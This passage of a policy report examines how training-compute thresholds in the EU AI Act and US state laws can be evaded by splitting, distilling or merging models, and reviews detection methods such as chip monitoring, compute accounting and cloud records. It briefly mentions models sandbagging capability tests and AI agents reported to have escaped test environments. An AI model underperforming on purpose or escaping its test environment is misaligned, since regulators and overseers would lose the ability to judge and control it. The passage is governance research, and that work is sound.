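This is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. The limit would exempt the many people who adapt published models with less than 1% of the original compute. In the eight-expert example, each expert adds 100% of the starting model's compute, so all the expert training would count. The proposal has to add up the steps, because otherwise a developer could train eight experts with 14% each, more than doubling the total compute, and none of it would count. The EU's rule is stricter because it has no minimum.

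Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing its training. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. They would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings. The Commission has since clarified in paragraph 121 that developers must count the compute used to train the starting model, but it makes no correction for the saving.

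The experiments on joined experts don't support as large a correction for copying a model into eight experts, although copying also enlarges the model. Training the experts separately reduced communication time more than it reduced FLOP. A threshold of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would cover every expert in the example before the developer joined any of them.

They offer two solutions for model reuse, which includes distillation. A regulator could cover the student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, or divide the threshold by ten for any model trained this way. Either rule would cover the distilled model in the example, because its teacher is above 10^25 FLOP and its own total of 2.8 × 10^24 is above the reduced EU threshold of 10^24.

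The factor of ten is an upper estimate. Part of the evidence for it compares the sizes of teacher and student, and part comes from reinforcement learning on tasks unlike those of a language model. In the language-model results that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher, a factor of 2.5. Lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models would therefore cover many students that are much weaker than a model at the ordinary threshold. A rule based on the teacher avoids choosing a factor, but it would also cover a tiny student that learned one narrow skill from a large model. The first version of New York's RAISE Act addressed this with a minimum cost.

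### Objections to counting widely

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, has published guidance on measuring training compute. Erben and colleagues used it as a baseline but found that it needed additions to cover everything that "cumulative" implies. They also set out objections to counting compute broadly, some from the industry's point of view and some their own. They drew partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

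One objection is that developers plan years ahead and need a stable definition. A company might expect to stay below the threshold by using a training technique whose compute doesn't count, then find that the regulator has changed the definition before the model's release. The Commission's guidelines don't remove this risk, because the Commission has reserved the right to change both the general approach and the list of exclusions.

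Erben and colleagues also warn that adding up the compute of merged models can overstate the result's capability, because merging two independently trained models does not necessarily combine their capabilities. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues tried to average experts that had no common starting model, and the attempts failed. Counting compute widely could also discourage developers from merging parallel training branches, which some, including Meta, already do routinely. The objection is weaker for experts that share a starting model and merge successfully. A developer whose merged model turns out weak can also contest its classification, although the duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

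Record-keeping is a further burden. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave small steps out of detailed tracking if those steps together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. In the eight-expert example, developers could leave out the joining step but not the experts, which each account for about a tenth of the total and together for more than four fifths.

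Erben and colleagues argue that it is unfair to treat a company that generates its own synthetic data differently from one that buys it, because both train on the same kind of material. They would not count the compute used to generate reusable data, though they acknowledge that recital 111 expressly includes synthetic data. The Commission counts that compute but exempts publicly available data, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. On that wording, the developer of the distilled model could publish the teacher's ten trillion tokens and lower the student's total from 2.8 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the model.

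## Finding undeclared splitting

The Commission can add up the compute behind a merged model only if it knows which parts went into it, and it currently relies on developers to report this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. A developer could therefore truthfully declare eight training runs, each below the threshold, without mentioning that they are parts of one model.

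### Monitoring built into chips

Some researchers propose building the check into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which handles everything that goes into or out of the chip. If anyone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign records.

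The guarantee processor would send a signed receipt with every result it passes on, recording the computation used to produce it. If three chips contribute 2 × 10^20, 3 × 10^20 and 5 × 10^20 FLOP to a result, the combined receipt shows 10^21. The receipts would trace the finished weights back to the random numbers that training started with. A developer could then prove that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP without revealing the exact total or the design. The processor could also enforce a limit by blocking any operation, including a merge of earlier results, that would push a result over it.

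This would work for separately trained experts if the developer joins them on monitored chips, because joining the weights also adds up their receipts. It would not work for networks that stay separate. Petrie and colleagues point out that a developer could train several networks, each below the limit, as modules of one larger system. The modules exchange so little data that the data passing through a guarantee processor doesn't show whether a network is a complete system or one module of many.

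They call such a system a mixture of experts, but their description fits separately trained experts and models behind a router, not ordinary MoE models. In an ordinary MoE model such as DeepSeek-V3, chips send tokens to experts on other machines at every sparse layer, so the receipts would cover the whole model.

Petrie and colleagues expect splitting to give only a partial advantage, because smaller experts perform worse, which should limit the whole system. They present this as intuition and report no experiment. Their expectation agrees with most of the evidence on routers and joined experts, but not with the results of agent teams in financial analysis.

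One remedy Petrie and colleagues propose is to set limits low enough to leave a margin for splitting. Weights that leave the monitored chips are a particular problem, because people could then combine them unobserved. Petrie and colleagues think combining models in this way is unlikely to add more capability than a tenfold increase in compute would. A margin covering that full amount would lower a limit of 10^25 FLOP to 10^24, which would also catch many weaker models that nobody intends to combine.

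They also suggest that developers report basic facts about each training run and the model's purpose. A regulator could then look for many similar runs happening at the same time. Eight runs of equal size that start in the same week from the same weights would stand out, although developers also train sets of similar models for ordinary reasons, such as comparing settings. Regulators could also require an authenticated connection between each human user and the network that answers, so that a developer cannot secretly pass the request from module to module.

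A regulator could introduce the reports sooner than the other remedies. Ansari says on-chip compute metering still needs research and development, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms. It would take about four more years for enough chips to have them.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting starts from the data centre instead of the model. The operator shows that permitted work took up nearly all of its chips' capacity, leaving too little for a forbidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the basic method, which has four steps:

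1. The verifier works out how many FLOP the data centre could have performed in a given period.
2. The operator lists every workload in that period, with the FLOP each one took.
3. The verifier checks the list, for example by re-running parts of the declared work and comparing the results.
4. The verifier adds up the list and compares the total with the capacity.

Take a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. In 90 days they can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the operator declares the following:

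| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training model A | 8 × 10^24 |
| Training model B | 8 × 10^24 |
| Answering users' requests | 10 × 10^24 |
| Experiments | 4 × 10^24 |
| Declared total | 30 × 10^24 |
| Capacity | 31 × 10^24 |
| Unexplained | 1 × 10^24 |

The unexplained remainder is a tenth of the EU threshold, so the operator cannot have trained an undeclared model above the threshold there in those 90 days. If the operator had left model B off the list, the remainder would have been 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the verifier would have had good reason to ask about the gap.

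Now suppose A and B are experts that the developer later joins into one model. The joined model took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the threshold, but the account stays the same. Compute accounting can reveal a missing run, but not that two declared runs trained parts of one model, because that depends on what the developer does with the weights afterwards.

It can also miss small parts. A 10% error in the capacity estimate is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the 2 × 10^24 that each expert's own training took in the earlier eight-expert example. Unexplained compute also adds up across sites, so somebody has to combine the accounts. Ten data centres with 10^24 unexplained FLOP each could together have done 10^25 FLOP of undeclared training.

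Verification is also difficult because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP while the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. Under the Commission's guidelines, repeated calculations don't count towards the threshold, so an honest developer could report the lower figure and leave 5 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained. The verifier needs both figures to account for all the computation.

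Even a perfect account covers only the data centres that the verifier knows about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore separate checking the declared uses of known data centres from ruling out hidden ones. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features in the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
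- sensors that measure, for instance, power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The three methods that depend on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the technical methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

Their proposals apply to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips could train one of the eight experts in about two months, so a single expert could fall just below that scale.

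### Compute structuring

Banks have long faced a similar problem. They must report large cash transactions, which helps the authorities find money laundering and tax evasion. If the reporting threshold is $10,000 and a customer deposits $9,000 on each of five days, no single deposit needs a report, but the bank can add up the deposits and notice the pattern.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that cloud companies do something similar with computation. They consider three kinds of compute structuring, in which a developer divides a large run into successive pieces, spreads it over several accounts or providers at once, or disguises it as other work.

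The proposal relies on records that cloud companies mostly keep already, such as which chips a customer rented, for how long, and how much data moved between machines. The companies would also have to verify customers' identities and report large workloads to one another or to a central body, using customer codes instead of names. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs, and that a developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months. They would consider the proposal successful if evading detection stretched training to three years or more, because other models would have overtaken the developer's model by then.

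The first step is to classify each workload by three measurements:

- the total number of operations
- the number of operations per second
- the speed of the connections between machines

If all three exceed set limits, or the customer declares the work as training, the provider labels it "training". If only one or two exceed their limits, the provider labels it "potentially training". For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 on the total, so that the provider also notices the parts of a divided run. The same proportion would give a limit of 10^23 for the EU. Training each expert in the eight-expert example takes 20 times that.

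In the second step, the provider or central body collects all of one customer's possible training workloads and adds up the compute used by those that ran one after another. It marks the customer for inspection if the total reaches the legal threshold or the combined speed is too high. It adds up workloads that ran at the same time only if they exchanged a lot of data. Some small experiments have cut the updates usually exchanged between copies of a model by a factor of about 500. But Seferis and Fist argue that in a very large run the remaining traffic would still be noticeable, partly because it would recur at regular intervals.

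They did not test the method on real or simulated cloud records, so there are no figures for how many cases it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. They argue for it case by case, for example that disguising a training run can add misleading activity but cannot reduce the computation it needs, so the run would still exceed the limits.

Seferis and Fist expect the method to fail only when the parts exchange almost no data during training, as with the separately trained experts of Sukhbaatar and colleagues. They note that nobody has shown this kind of training to work for the largest models. But this is the case that matters for undeclared splitting, and the comparison with banking doesn't hold here, because five deposits of $9,000 always add up to $45,000, whereas five training runs may produce five unrelated models.

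A regulator could close the gap by adding up the compute from all of a customer's large training runs, whether or not the runs exchange data. This would also flag every company that trains several unrelated models at once. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because so few companies can afford training on this scale, but an inspector would still have to determine whether the models are parts of one system.

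The method also needs reliable information about workloads and customers. According to Ansari, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but its accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers, and researchers have not systematically tested it against attempts to disguise training. Identity checks are also less reliable when a customer divides its work among providers or countries. Cloud records exclude computation on a developer's own hardware.

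### One run spread over many sites

A developer might also train a single model across many small sites linked over the internet. This is still one run with one compute total, so the developer conceals the hardware. With separate models, all the hardware may be known and every run declared, and the developer conceals only the connection between the models.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that a determined developer could train a model above every existing or proposed compute threshold on clusters that each stay below every proposed monitoring threshold. This conclusion relies on a simulation that extrapolates well beyond published experiments. The largest published run with the main technique used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold.

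Rahman's recommended counter-measures focus on chips. Owners would have to report acquiring, transferring or scrapping them. This is especially effective against a dispersed run, which is less efficient than a run in one place and so needs more chips. Clusters would have to be registered if they exceeded a limit on either computing speed or memory. Exchanging coded signals with servers at known places could also verify a chip's approximate location, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If many chips stopped responding, the authorities would have a reason to investigate. Rahman would combine these measures with whistleblower programmes, on-site inspections, forensic accounting and ordinary intelligence work.

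A chip registry would help less with separately trained experts. It might show that one company owns all the chips involved, but a large developer would own them anyway.

Rahman thinks the extra cost of dispersed training makes it unattractive to developers at present, though tighter regulation could change that. Rahman, Seferis and Fist, Petrie and colleagues, and Erben and colleagues report no real case of a developer deliberately splitting training to stay below a threshold. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because regulators have had few ways to detect it.

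### Checks available to European regulators

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues list ways to verify that developers have correctly reported all their training runs. Most of these methods could also help detect splitting, but few could link two declared runs to each other.

| Method | What the regulator would examine | What it could show about splitting |
|---|---|---|
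| Comparing estimates | Compute calculated from the model's design, from chip use and possibly from energy use | An understated run, but no link between runs |
| Cloud records | Chips, time and network connections used by each customer | An upper limit on the customer's training compute |
| Customer identification | Ownership and purpose of large cloud accounts | Several accounts with the same owner |
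| Map of large clusters | Company announcements, chip sales, satellite images | Which companies could have trained the parts |
| Performance check | Benchmark scores compared with declared compute | A model that is too good for its declared total |
| Whistleblowing | Reports from staff of developers and cloud companies | The plan to combine the parts |

Comparing estimates is the easiest method to introduce, because developers already have to document the information it requires. However, estimates from design and from hardware can differ by a factor of two for innocent reasons, and Erben and colleagues treat a gap as implausible only when it exceeds a factor of ten, so many understated totals could fall in between. A developer could also falsify both sets of figures consistently. A regulator could discover this only with access to the hardware, directly or through a trusted third party.

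Cloud records don't depend on the developer's word, unless the developer and the cloud company are closely linked or belong to the same group. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators a right to cloud companies' data. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers for records as proof of compliance.

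The performance check is the only method in the table that starts from the finished model. A regulator can use scaling laws to make a rough estimate of a model's compute from its benchmark scores. If a developer joined eight experts and declared only the compute for one, the model might score higher than its declared compute would predict. An efficient model whose compute was fully declared, such as DeepSeek-V3, would too. An unusually high score can therefore justify further questions, but it doesn't prove that a developer concealed anything.

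### The power to demand information

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation even when a model is below 10^25 FLOP. The documentation must cover the model's design, the training process, the computation and time used for training, and the energy consumed, and the AI Office can ask to see it. A developer that released a joined model while hiding the separate training runs behind it would have to falsify or omit part of this record. If the models stay separate behind a router, the developer could document each one accurately without mentioning the others.

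The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists powers to request documentation, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and any further information needed to show that it complies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its purpose, the information wanted, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

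The Commission could probably use Article 91 to ask whether two models came from the same starting weights, or whether a released model contains parts from other runs. Asking directly would make concealment riskier, since a false answer can lead to a fine. But the Commission has to know which developer to ask, and the article covers developers of general-purpose models, not the cloud companies that rent them chips.

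The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In November, the Commission was still analysing answers about outside testing and monitoring when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The reported topics did not include training compute or splitting.

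The November questions also show that developers' reporting can be incomplete. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Those incidents affected other companies, which therefore had reason to notice them, whereas secretly splitting training across two runs need not affect anyone outside the developer.

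An employee may be the only person able to report such a plan. The Commission has introduced a complaints tool and a whistleblower tool with confidentiality measures, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The EU's general whistleblower protections also apply to breaches of the AI Act. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Training eight experts and joining them would take a sizeable technical team, but the engineers on a single run might not know what the company planned to do with the result.

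## Changing the threshold or using a different trigger

Regulators could also change the test for which developers the rules cover. They could move the compute threshold, adjust the compute figure for efficiency, judge a model by its size, reach or abilities, or regulate companies instead of models. Some of these tests are already law, usually alongside a compute threshold, while others are only proposals.

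### Moving the threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technical developments make this necessary. The Commission can do so by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the Act.

A lower threshold would compensate for more efficient training. A threshold of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which allows for a sevenfold saving from sparsity, would cover DeepSeek-V3. It would also cover each of the eight specialists behind a router in the earlier example, which took 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. Their developer could divide the work among smaller specialists, but each would be weaker. The drawback is that weaker dense models, including Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, would come under the same duties.

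Regulators may also have reason to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that regulators set thresholds as a precaution, because they don't yet know which models are dangerous. If models above the threshold turn out to be fairly harmless, or society gets better at defending itself, the threshold should rise. It therefore needs to fall no faster than algorithms improve. Cheaper chips let more developers afford a given amount of training, but they don't make the resulting model more capable. The Act nonetheless lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for an update, which Heim and Koessler suspect is a misunderstanding.

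The Act's wording supports both raising and lowering the threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a group that changes over time, so the threshold would have to rise with the largest training runs. But the Act also names algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the threshold, and these support lowering it.

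France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold and also giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to handle the question separately from its wider simplification of EU digital law. In April 2026, with the question still open, Bertuzzi described it as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market without making the law unpredictable. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold by late 2026.

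If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the joined model in the earlier example, at 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall outside the systemic-risk presumption. Its developer would no longer have a reason to split the training or hide the parts. A developer with a larger budget could use more compute than before while staying under the threshold, since eight separate models could each use almost 10^26 FLOP.

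### How many models a fixed number will cover

The pressure to revise the figure comes largely from growth in the number of models above it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from estimates of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. They forecast the following totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
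|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute available for AI. One detailed analysis estimated that it was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the compute used to train the notable models in a public database had grown 6.3-fold a year. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, for an average of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

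In that pattern, models ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total, so each tenfold band of training compute contained roughly the same number of models. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, so cutting a threshold tenfold would add about that many models each year. The real number would probably be higher, because the database leaves out many smaller models.

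The forecast includes models that the EU will not regulate. Some will never be on sale in Europe, and some may not be general-purpose. Kumar and Manning also did not count companies that modify a model, which can acquire duties of their own. The result also depends on the share of total compute used in the largest single run, which they varied between 5% and 50%.

A regulator could avoid most of this growth by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. The number of new models covered would then stay at 14 to 16 a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. No law reviewed here uses such a threshold. The threshold would rise further above efficient models every year. If the largest run took 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, and a sparse model could use thirty times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and stay below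 it. Developers would also have to know how much compute the largest run used, which its developer may not publish.

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a different automatic adjustment. As chips became cheaper, developers could have used more compute before reaching its $100 million cost threshold. This would have protected small firms, but it would not have addressed models that need less compute.

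### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that models of equal capability get similar numbers. In its simplest form:

effective compute = training compute × (compute an older method needs / compute the new method needs)

Both figures in the brackets are the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a new method needs a quarter of the compute, the fraction is four, and a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

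A sparse model would lose its advantage under such a rule. Assuming a sevenfold compute saving, DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 2.3 × 10^25, more than twice the EU threshold. A regulator could also compare it with Llama 3.1 405B. The two performed about equally well overall, so DeepSeek-V3's effective compute would be about the same as Llama's training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The figure would be higher if the comparison used competition mathematics, where DeepSeek-V3 was clearly better, and lower if it used prediction of ordinary text, where Llama was slightly better.

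These differences show the main difficulty with effective compute, which is that it depends on the performance measure. Prediction error is fairly easy to measure but only loosely connected to what people can do with a model. Benchmark scores are closer to real abilities, though developers can train for them. According to Heim and Koessler, researchers haven't agreed on which measure to use or at what stage of development to take it. Results also change with the prompting method, such as whether the tester first shows the model worked examples.

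A developer can know a model's planned training compute before training, but not its effective compute. An outsider may need details of the algorithms to check the figure, and companies guard those details closely. Heim and Koessler therefore recommended in 2024 that regulators not use effective compute yet, although they found it highly promising. They suggested a fixed basket of benchmarks as a common standard. AI companies already had the information to use effective compute internally to decide when a model needed new safety tests.

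If experts were trained separately and then joined, a regulator would measure the joined model and would not need a record of every training run behind it. This would help against concealment, unless the developer made the model underperform in the test. Complete models behind a router would each have their own effective compute. To cover a team of agents, the regulator would have to test them together, and the result would depend on how much computation they were allowed to use.

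### Parameter counts, Annex XIII and designation

The number of parameters is easier to establish, because anyone with the model's weights can count them, but it is a poor threshold for sparse models. Developers can raise the total by adding experts without an equal gain in capability, or remove parameters from a finished model and lose little capability. In the experiment that found a sevenfold saving in compute, counting total parameters would have overstated the sparse model's capability almost threefold, and counting only active parameters would have understated it sevenfold.

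Total parameters could still help a regulator find experts that a developer has joined without declaring them, because a file that keeps the experts side by side is much larger than one expert. The count doesn't help if the developer averages the experts' weights, because the file is then no larger than one expert. Nor does it help if the models stay separate behind a router, because each has its own parameter count.

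The EU uses parameter counts as one consideration among several. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists criteria for deciding whether a model below 10^25 FLOP has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on capability tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
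- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high with at least 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

This power of designation is in force, and the Commission can use it on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, cited the panel's recommendations when she defended the Act's ability to keep up with new developments.

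Designation works well for a capable sparse model because low training compute doesn't exempt it. But a model has to be compared with the most advanced models of the day. DeepSeek-V3 might have qualified when it matched Llama 3.1 405B, but the case for designating it would be much weaker in late 2026. The Commission could also designate a joined model without proving how its developer had trained the parts. The number of users is a less useful criterion for a product made of several models, since they may all serve the same customers.

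The Commission also designates models case by case, usually after they are already in use, and it needs evidence to do so. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points out that developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no duty to report serious incidents, even if their model contributes to a death. The companies best placed to show that a model below the threshold is dangerous may therefore not have to report incidents to the Commission. Work on the criteria has also slowed. In February 2026 the Commission placed systemic-risk criteria among its lower priorities for that year, according to LexisNexis.

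### Testing capabilities directly

Capability is already the underlying legal test in the EU AI Act, since crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of high-impact capabilities. The Act provides for developers to rebut this presumption only "exceptionally".

A regulator could drop the presumption and test every model. Evaluators use standardised benchmarks, which make models easy to compare, and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get a model to do something dangerous. Both measure something closer to the risk than training compute does. But failing to find an ability doesn't show that the model lacks it, since slightly rewording a question can change the result. Developers can also choose favourable tests or sandbag, which means deliberately making a model do badly.

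Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that starting regulation only when someone finds a dangerous ability would reward developers for not looking for one. Outsiders still depend heavily on developers' own research to learn what new models can do, so such a rule could leave regulators knowing less than before.

Testing every model would be expensive as well. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published after the veto of SB 1047, defends a two-stage process in which compute is used to identify the few models worth testing, and any restrictions then depend on the test results. Without the first stage, start-ups would have to pay to evaluate models that almost certainly pose no serious risk. The largest companies could absorb that cost more easily.

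A capability test gives no advantage to a sparse model, or to a joined model if the evaluator tests it after joining. Tests of the separate experts could miss abilities that appear only when the router combines them. Systems built from several complete models are harder to cover, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of models. Eight models can form 247 different combinations of two or more, before anyone changes their instructions or tools. An evaluator can test the product a company currently sells, but not every system that a customer might later assemble.

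### Regulating the company

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 both include company-level tests, which in SB 53 is a $500 million revenue threshold. Three states had enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026, according to the US advocacy group ARI (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, and Congress was considering several bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the state laws with international rules and finds that they agree more on how to govern frontier AI than on what to govern.

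California's revenue test applies only to companies with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it doesn't close the gaps in the state's compute threshold. The test exempts small companies from some duties, but it doesn't cover large companies that keep each model below the threshold by dividing their training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a company-level trigger that works without a compute threshold. It would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and the trigger could instead count only spending on compute. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published the proposal in July 2025, and no legislature is known to have adopted it in that form.

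Once a company is covered, it no longer matters how much compute each model took to train or what counts as a single model. A company that trained eight experts would have the same duties whether it combined them, kept them behind a router or had them work as agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan give this as one of their reasons for the approach. They see no basis for assuming that hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

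The duties could depend on the company's decisions instead of its model releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular disclosures about new capabilities, plus a disclosure before any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. A company planning to rearrange existing models into a team, as in the earlier GPT-5 example, would have to disclose this if the expected gain was large enough, even if the change involved no training.

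A company might respond by splitting into subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. Banking regulators look at common control, and labour law can treat related firms as a single employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. Records of common ownership are also easier to find than evidence that models share starting weights. The trigger would not cover independent companies that each train and publish one expert, or a small firm that downloads the experts and combines them.

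A $1 billion spending trigger would also miss capable models from companies with modest budgets. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek-V3's main training run cost about $5.3 million, so $1 billion would pay for more than 180 runs of that size. At the same rate, training the joined model with 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $31 million. Research, staff and failed runs add a great deal, but a company could still exceed the EU's compute threshold while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their trigger would leave out dangerous models behind the frontier if such models became common, and say they have no very good answer to this problem.

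They also discuss a hybrid that would cover all of a company's activities once it had trained one model above 10^26 FLOP. This would extend scrutiny to the company's smaller models, but a developer that kept every model below that threshold would still not be covered.

### Do compute thresholds wear out?

Before that proposal, Dean Ball had become one of the best-known critics of compute thresholds through his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In his spring 2024 post *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he starts from the fact that compute is a cost. Banks generally want to grow even though US law imposes extra rules on those above a certain size, whereas AI developers already want to use less compute for the same result, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Ball also cites the Japanese company Sakana AI, which used very little new compute to merge existing open models into one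 that scored better than either original.

He thinks a regulator can respond in two ways, and that both fail. If the threshold rises with the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If the threshold stays fixed, it eventually covers much of the industry. Kumar and Manning's forecast supports his claim about a fixed threshold.

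Heim and Koessler agree that better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability, but do not call this circumvention. With a given design and training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model, which probably poses less risk. Better methods come gradually, and regulators can adjust. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as a first filter before capability tests, so it matters less that compute is a crude measure.

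Sparse models are a test of the claim that progress is gradual. DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B about five months later, with less than a tenth of the compute. That looks abrupt, although sparse designs were already available when Meta chose a dense one. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball describes the original GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model, which OpenAI has not confirmed. If he is right, a threshold meant for models of GPT-4's class already allowed for part of the saving from sparsity.

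Ball's stronger evidence came from reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved mainly through reinforcement learning and longer thinking, and its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at programming. A few months earlier, Heim and Koessler had written that improvements after the main training run were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. They also recommended not counting that later training, because it usually made up about 1% of the total compute. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates of 10% to 20%. Caputo (2025) also warned that rules based on the main training run would become less effective as developers relied less on it.

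The EU count already includes reinforcement learning, so part of this criticism applies to Heim and Koessler's recommendation more than to the law. In reply, Transformer proposes counting more kinds of compute, or covering models whose capabilities match those of models above the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also favours a broad count, and warns that excluding repeated calculations or abandoned branches of training would help developers game the total. The Commission does exclude repeated calculations. By contrast, Meyers and colleagues say that companies and officials will spend their effort arguing about the number instead of the risk, and want the AI Office to reconsider the number's role. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of their project but are not responsible for its conclusions.

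The defenders argue that companies have little incentive to conceal their training runs. Transformer wrote that it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lying to the government about it. This is reasonable for a single frontier run but less convincing for separately trained experts near the EU threshold, where the chips might cost tens of millions of dollars and the developer could describe every run truthfully. Ball acknowledged that training a frontier model across many sites might never be feasible.

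The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Ball was willing in 2024 to keep reporting duties for the largest runs, and Heim and Koessler would not let compute alone determine the final safety measures. A compute threshold works best for finding new dangers when they first appear, since the most capable models still tend to be among those with the most training compute. It works much less well once smaller or cheaper systems have the same capabilities. Transformer leaves that problem aside, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test does not solve it.

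The table sets the triggers against the three claims about sparsity, divided training and concealment.

| Trigger and status in late 2026 | Capable sparse model | Divided training | Concealed parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold; in force in the EU and California | Missed if its total is low | EU adds up joined experts; separate models probably count separately | Depends on the developer's declaration |
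| Lower compute threshold; proposal | Covered more often, along with weaker dense models | Each part must be smaller | Less to gain, but no new evidence |
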